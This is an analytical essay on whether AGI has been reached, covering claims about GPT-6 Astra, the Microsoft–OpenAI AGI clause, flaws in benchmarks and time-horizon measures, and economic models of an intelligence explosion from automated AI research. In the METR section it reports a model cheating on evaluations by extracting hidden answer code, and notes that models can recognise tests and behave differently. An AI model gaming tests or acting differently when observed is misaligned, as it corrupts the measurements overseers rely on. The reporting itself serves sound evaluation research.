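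At the briefing, someone asked Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. His answer is better evidence than any of the headlines. According to a report from *The New Stack* quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the smartest and best aligned in the world and listing its test results. It is most accurate to say that Brockman claimed AGI as a personal belief but declined to make it a formal claim by the company.

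In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for seeing that "intelligent" was not well defined and replacing the question with a test that a machine could pass or fail. He offered no such test for AGI at the briefing.

His own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age. Yet in July, according to Gizmodo, Altman had said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for a runaway rise in machine intelligence. An official who wanted OpenAI's view of whether AGI existed could have found support for several answers within a few months.

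On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on and is a major partner of OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. Marcus helped to develop the Hendrycks definition, but in this argument he relied instead on a bet about ten difficult tasks, several of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence than AGI. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Miles Brundage, who agreed the ten tasks, count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

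Other critics doubted that the evidence could support any such claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks the word "general" means there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Johnson said she did not believe that Astra was AGI, since no definition was stable enough to judge it against. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement on Astra, since it weakens a confident denial as much as it weakens Brockman's claim that Astra is AGI.

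By November people were having the same argument about superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that on 20 November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later Musk posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, without naming a model or offering evidence.

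Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI work, was more careful than Musk. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences, according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

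There is little reason to take Brockman's and Musk's statements literally, since neither man said what he was measuring. Taken literally, they would put superintelligence eleven weeks after AGI, and even the six months allowed for recognition in the earlier example would have been too long. But a government that had decided to wait for an announcement would have this sort of evidence in front of it.

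### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

The public evidence does not show that Astra is AGI under OpenAI's own charter, which requires a system to do most economically valuable work better than people can. Axios describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a contract, and OpenAI says it can fill out a draft tax return. AGI Society lists a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But Bauschard finds no evidence that Astra meets the charter's standard, and if the charter covers physical work, Astra falls well short. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself but does it faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark, but its speed matters a good deal under the charter because the definition is based on work.

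Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a stronger case under DeepMind's levels than under the definition in OpenAI's own charter. Astra is clearly at least Emerging, and it is plausibly Competent if "most" means a little over half of human cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect a general system to be able to learn new skills, and AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Walsh's eight-year-old is not a decisive objection, since a Competent system is allowed some embarrassing failures. But there is no agreed list of tasks, so nobody can say that Astra is Competent.

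Astra probably fails the Hendrycks test, because a model that still earns nothing for storing long-term memories cannot score above 90, however well it does elsewhere. Its best result on the unfamiliar puzzles came with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and Hendrycks and his co-authors would be unlikely to count that as the model's own memory. Bauschard notes the counter-argument that people also rely on notebooks, calculators and colleagues, so it isn't obvious why an AI system should have to qualify without its tools. That is a sensible point if the question is what the system can do in the world, but the Hendrycks test is meant to measure whether the machine has the same range of abilities as a person.

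Astra most clearly falls short of AGI under Hassabis's definition, which requires reasonably consistent ability across everything the brain can do. Bauschard concludes that the evidence does not show robust ability across the full range of real life or open-ended invention. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also regards invention as the main remaining gap. ARC Prize said that Astra represented "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

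A mathematical result complicates this last verdict. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, which outside experts had yet to check. AGI Society says the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Proving an old conjecture is a lesser feat than inventing general relativity, but it is closer to invention than routine work such as completing a tax return. So while the public argued over whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI already had a stronger candidate that nobody outside the company could examine.

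### What a declaration changes for the company

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause that set this condition back to 2019. The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to dispute the declaration.

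A contract on those terms needs a more precise definition than "most economically valuable work". In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A court could apply that test, but a government could learn very little from it about what a system could do. A narrow product might pass if its market were huge, and a dangerous system that nobody sold would fail.

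The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel had verified AGI. Its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud would also last only until AGI. However, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI built after AGI, so a declaration would matter less than before.

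In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI milestone in their agreement with calendar dates. Microsoft (2026) describes a non-exclusive licence that runs to 2032, and payments from OpenAI, up to a fixed total, that continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says it is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the agreement no longer provides for a panel to rule on AGI or formally requires OpenAI to announce it. Brockman's answer at the September briefing confirms that the AGI trigger had been removed.

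So when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, this did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, the same claim, made formally, would have gone to the panel. The clause's history is also a warning for anyone who wants to write AGI into law. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a loose definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before choosing to use dates instead.

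Share sales give companies another reason to talk about AGI, because a belief that they have reached it might raise their share price. They also give companies a reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements, especially in an offering document. Exame reports that the new terms help prepare OpenAI for a future stock-market flotation. Buyers would reasonably have worried about a contract whose payments depended on an event that nobody could define.

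Companies seem to choose their words differently in formal documents. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* describes how the investment company The Motley Fool counted references to AGI and superintelligence in filings with the US securities regulator. From January 2023 to mid-October 2026, 29 companies used such terms about their own business, and nine of them first did so in an offering document. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity or part of their strategy, and six described it as a risk. None of Nvidia's 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023 mentioned AGI, although its chief executive had said publicly that AGI had arrived.

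A declaration might also attract regulation. A company that tells customers it has built AGI will find it harder to tell legislators that AGI is far off. Siegler worries that such proclamations will feed the growing backlash against AI. For now the consequences are only political, because a company takes on no new legal duties when one of its executives declares AGI. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft gave it a reason to declare AGI early. If a law attached heavy duties to the word, such as inspections or a halt to research, companies would instead have a reason to adopt Hassabis's definition and point to whatever their models still could not do.

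### Whether any government has to decide

In February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI and asked a Californian court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, before any ruling. The judge would have been interpreting a private agreement, and the AGI clause has since been removed, so a court can no longer give an official answer even in this way.

In the United States, officials looked at Astra before its release, and Brockman said they found nothing that OpenAI had to change. The Next Web explains that this means less than it may seem to, because an executive order of June 2026 only lets developers volunteer to give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, and expressly does not authorise licensing or advance approval. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency,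 uses a classified set of tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". This legal category covers models that the government may want to examine, and including a model in it is not a finding that the model is AGI.

The European Union has stronger powers but no clearer answer on what counts as AGI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself if a company's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert, and it can demand access to the source code. These powers apply only once a model is on the market. The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but doesn't compare the model with a human. Agüera y Arcas might recognise a model that meets this definition as AGI, but Hassabis would not.

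Neither the American order nor the AI Act makes anyone responsible for deciding whether AGI exists, and no other government is known to have taken on that task. The standards body that Hassabis proposes would not do it either. It would write safety benchmarks and test models against them. He wants governments to set it up in the "precious window before AGI arrives". That window is still open by his definition of AGI, but it closed in September by Brockman's account.

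## Why tests give no clear signal that AGI has arrived

A government that adopted one of these definitions would still have to find out whether a particular system met it. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Getting from a benchmark to a claim about general ability takes five steps:

1. A designer chooses tasks to stand for an ability, such as mathematical reasoning.
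2. The designer writes the questions and a method of marking them, usually an automatic one.
3. A tester runs the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.
4. The tester turns the results into a score, which means deciding what counts as success.
5. Readers take the score as evidence of what the system can do outside the test.

Well-known tests have run into trouble at every one of these steps.

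### Tests that models outgrow

In July 2025 the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

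Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score close to the maximum. The benchmark then shows that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. Researchers can write a harder test, but its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Some stop being useful sooner, because their questions leak into training data or because developers tune their models to prominent tests.

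If a legislature had decided in July 2025 to treat a score of 90 per cent on the Tier 4 mathematics problems as the arrival of AGI, a system would have reached that score within 14 months. Few people would have accepted this as AGI, because a system can be superb at mathematics and still be unable to run an office. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. By 2018 language models were beating people at a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

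### Faulty questions

In SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding ability, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source programs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug properly might have scored as little as 84 per cent.

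OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so high scores could reflect memory as well as skill. Flaws in the test could also produce mediocre scores. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Epoch had already addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, in June. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Epoch has now reviewed other benchmarks and that some common ones have severe issues. Designers can correct such mistakes, but this takes time, and the errors may be hard to see until models are good enough to expose them.

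### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, both published on the same day.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets each model decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did.

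| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW had itself repeated. Astra's 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter had been compared with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

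Other models show similar gains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled its results. Strands Agents is a software kit for building AI agents, and its developers claim an even larger gain for their own product, saying they raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent.

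ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. A government worried about what a system can do should care more about results with the best harness anyone can build, since a company or an attacker would use that harness. But harnesses can improve after the test without any change to the model, so a single official test shows only the minimum the system can do.

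Comparisons between the newest models have similar problems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and said the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks are 7 per cent of the test, enough to affect the size of the lead.

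### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has a measure designed to outlast any one set of questions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

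chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a 4-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on one that takes 64 hours.

Those invented values are close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 4 hours at 80 per cent. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar, because reliability is the main problem with these systems. Asked for a 99 per cent horizon, METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks would distort the result.

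A time horizon also averages over very uneven performance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR needs tasks that the model cannot do to locate the horizon, and it has been running out of them. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. In its February progress report, METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration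 was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

The results still have some value despite the noise. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She noted that the human times for many of the longest tasks were estimated rather than measured.

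Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
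| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. This may well have been right, but the judgement relied partly on the developer's own numbers, so it did not give officials an independent measurement. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so even a robust score may not show what they would do elsewhere.

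METR has since added much longer tasks. The new results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tests can measure more capable models than the old ones could, but at that rate models will complete tasks of more than two months within a year, and METR will need longer tasks again.

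### From test tasks to real work

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other ways they differ from ordinary jobs. The model doesn't have to work with anyone else, it rarely has to conserve scarce resources, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He thinks the graph is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His conclusion goes too far, since software work matters a great deal to AI companies, but METR accepts much of the criticism. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

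In the November update, METR therefore included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests are small, and the second is hard to mark, but they cover abilities that coding benchmarks barely test.

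OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal records that in October the company's agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the four-to-eight-hour research tasks were like the tasks used in tests, a model with a time horizon of a working week should complete far more than 35 per cent of them.

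Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance on real tasks is large and growing. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long its contractors take. They are new to each project, and someone who already knows the code may finish in a tenth of the time.

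OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents as the models improved, according to the technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they started giving agents harder work, the models improved faster than the success rates in the company records suggest. Naam's evidence is therefore a weaker guide to how fast the models are improving, though it is still a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as a week of unsupervised work.

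### Measuring the trend instead

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the question of a threshold. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks and estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, on the same scale. Its formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch fits all these values together, so no model has to take every test. Old and new models can share a scale much as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings, because enough others have played both sets of opponents.

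Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second, which is close to METR's own estimates.

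If the index began rising by 40 points a year, Brockman and Hassabis could both see that something had changed, whatever they thought about AGI. A government could respond without settling the definition of AGI. But even a sharp acceleration takes time to confirm. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the index would be only 3.5 points above its old path after three months, and one unusually good release might produce the same gap.

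Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. A straight line on the index could therefore hide an acceleration or a slowdown in real ability, and no point on the line marks AGI. Because the index blends many skills, it could also rise steadily while the skills needed for AI research jumped. A jump in those skills is the change most likely to start the period between AGI and superintelligence.

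### Why economic signs come late

Economic statistics reflect real use, unlike tests, since a firm that pays for AI presumably finds it useful. But they lag behind what AI can do, because adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and the figures then take time to collect.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported from Census Bureau data in August 2026. At that pace, it would rise by only six points during a 12-month window and not reach half of firms until 2031. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

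Productivity figures show a similar lag. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job displacement in August, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Some uses of AI can also grow quickly without showing up in national figures. Mowshowitz reports that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, but from a base so small that the growth has not yet had a noticeable effect on the overall economy.

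Large job losses would not prove that AGI had arrived either, since narrow systems could put many people out of work first.

### Combining imperfect measures

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the tools for forecasting AGI are immature. Few forecasts have come due, so nobody knows how well the methods work, and there is no real-time view of what models can do. They advise against looking for one definitive benchmark. They recommend that governments and philanthropists pay organisations outside the AI companies to keep writing new tests, some with fresh questions every month and others with secret questions. They think annual assessments will be too slow if the decisive changes come in the late 2020s, so they want officials to track several indicators in real time, including time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

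Using several measures is sensible, but adding more helps only if they go wrong in different ways. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3, most of METR's tasks and many of the tests combined in an index all favour work with checkable answers. If models are unusually good at such work, all these measures will overstate their general ability, and the agreement between them will be weaker evidence than it seems. A few tests of judgement and records of real work would add more information than ten more coding benchmarks.

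In November 2026, such a mixture of tests would have shown Astra scoring at or near the maximum in mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, and finishing some week-long software tasks. It would also have shown models failing to design one useful evaluation, and agents failing most half-day research tasks at OpenAI. Such uneven results count against AGI under Hassabis's definition. They do little to settle whether a system is AGI under OpenAI's charter, because nobody has measured how well AI does most economically valuable work.

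Sarma and colleagues think the automation of AI research is the indicator most relevant to a sudden jump, and that AI companies are best placed to track it. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

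## How automated AI research could shorten the transition

Economists have turned I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion into equations. In these models, progress can accelerate, hold steady or slow down, depending on a few numbers for which researchers have only rough estimates.

### Once round the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if an AI system could do every task that a researcher at an AI company does, but the company bought no more chips. The system would find a better training method, or a way to run models with fewer calculations. The same chips could then run more copies of the system, or a smarter version of it. These would find the next improvement, and the cycle would repeat. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating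 on a fixed stock of chips.

The first cycle of the loop could add a very large research workforce. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a leading model can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. According to Chan and colleagues, only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

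The first copies might be slow, however. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. That would roughly double the company's research workforce, and the larger increase would come only when the system became cheaper to run.

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that the doubling time could fall to a month or two once AI does all the research. To show what might happen after that, they imagine a single AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Later doublings take more papers because the easy discoveries have already been made. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18,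 four AIs need four and a half months. In this example, progress slows even though the number of AIs doubles each time.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

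### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or helps to produce more chips. The software loop is the quickest because a company can install a new program on machines it already owns. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

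A better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chip and a data centre has installed it, which usually takes a year or more. Producing more chips of any design takes years, because companies have to build and equip factories and find electricity for the data centres. So if the window lasts only 12 months, almost all the acceleration has to come from software running on chips that companies already have or have ordered. Over five years, better chip designs and higher chip production could also contribute a good deal.

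### The equation and an example

The standard model of the software loop has one equation:

dS/dt = k · E^λ · S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a given chip can do, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures the returns to added effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, every doubling of S halves the percentage improvement that the same effort yields.

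Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E shows that the growth rate of S varies as

S^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, continues at a constant percentage rate if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β plays the same role as the returns to research effort in Chan and colleagues' calculation, where the threshold was also 1.

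Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 4 months | 13.9 months | 81 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, but suppose it is ten, which would make software 1,024 times as efficient. The hypothetical government delays from the first section add up to 27 months. A government with those delays would be 4 months late in the first case, but would have 13 months to spare in the second and 54 in the third.

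With λ − β at 0.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 31 months, which is impossible, so one of the exponents has to change before then.

### Estimating the returns

Researchers estimate λ/β by dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which the effort behind it has grown. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson take a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year and growth of about 7 per cent in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. This gives a ratio of 4, though they warn that the figure is especially shaky.

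Epoch has made more careful estimates for particular fields, and Eth and Davidson report these central values:

| Field | Returns to research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the five. Its range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data do not rule out a slowdown. They then adjust the figures by judgement. Some kinds of software improvement multiply one another's effects, and measures of efficiency do not capture new abilities, so they raise their best guess for today's AI to between 1 and 4. Past researchers also had more computing power every year, which the software loop on its own would not provide, so they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2. They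 conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all the research, but give no percentage. The adjustments are large enough to move the estimate across 1 in either direction, so the conclusion relies on their judgement at least as much as on Epoch's data.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper from Forethought, the organisation that published their analysis, models the size of an explosion as well as its speed. Size depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit. One of the paper's authors explains in a comment that these limits came from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain. The author calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed for. A wider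 range would give more probability to very dramatic explosions. Any percentage from this model therefore depends heavily on the interviewees' guesses.

The newest estimate comes from a GovAI paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

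An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and everyone waits for the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output for the case where AI labour is unlimited but people still have to do some of the tasks:

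highest output = output of people alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the ceiling is about 6 times the output of people alone when AI can do half the tasks, and 366 times when it can do nine tenths. The acceleration could therefore be very large before research is fully automated, provided the AI labour is cheap enough to come near the ceiling.

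Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. It occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that sampled each input according to its uncertainty.

Tadepalli counts any sustained acceleration as an explosion, even a gentle one, so the 49 per cent is not the chance of a short window. In the example above, with λ equal to 1 and the central efficiency figure of 1.07, ten doublings take 33 months instead of 40. At the top of the range, 2.52, they take less than 12 months.

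The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency gains and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, although the progress is already under way and companies could measure it.

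### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power needed to run AI researchers and leaves out the computing power researchers use to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, running AI researchers and training new models as separate possible bottlenecks.

If thinking can't replace experiments, a shortage of chips to run them could severely limit AI research. Suppose a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, and that the two inputs started out equally important. If one can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 2), research effort rises 266-fold. If replacing one with the other is hard (an elasticity of 0.5), research effort roughly doubles, and it would never more than double, however many researchers the company added.

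Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

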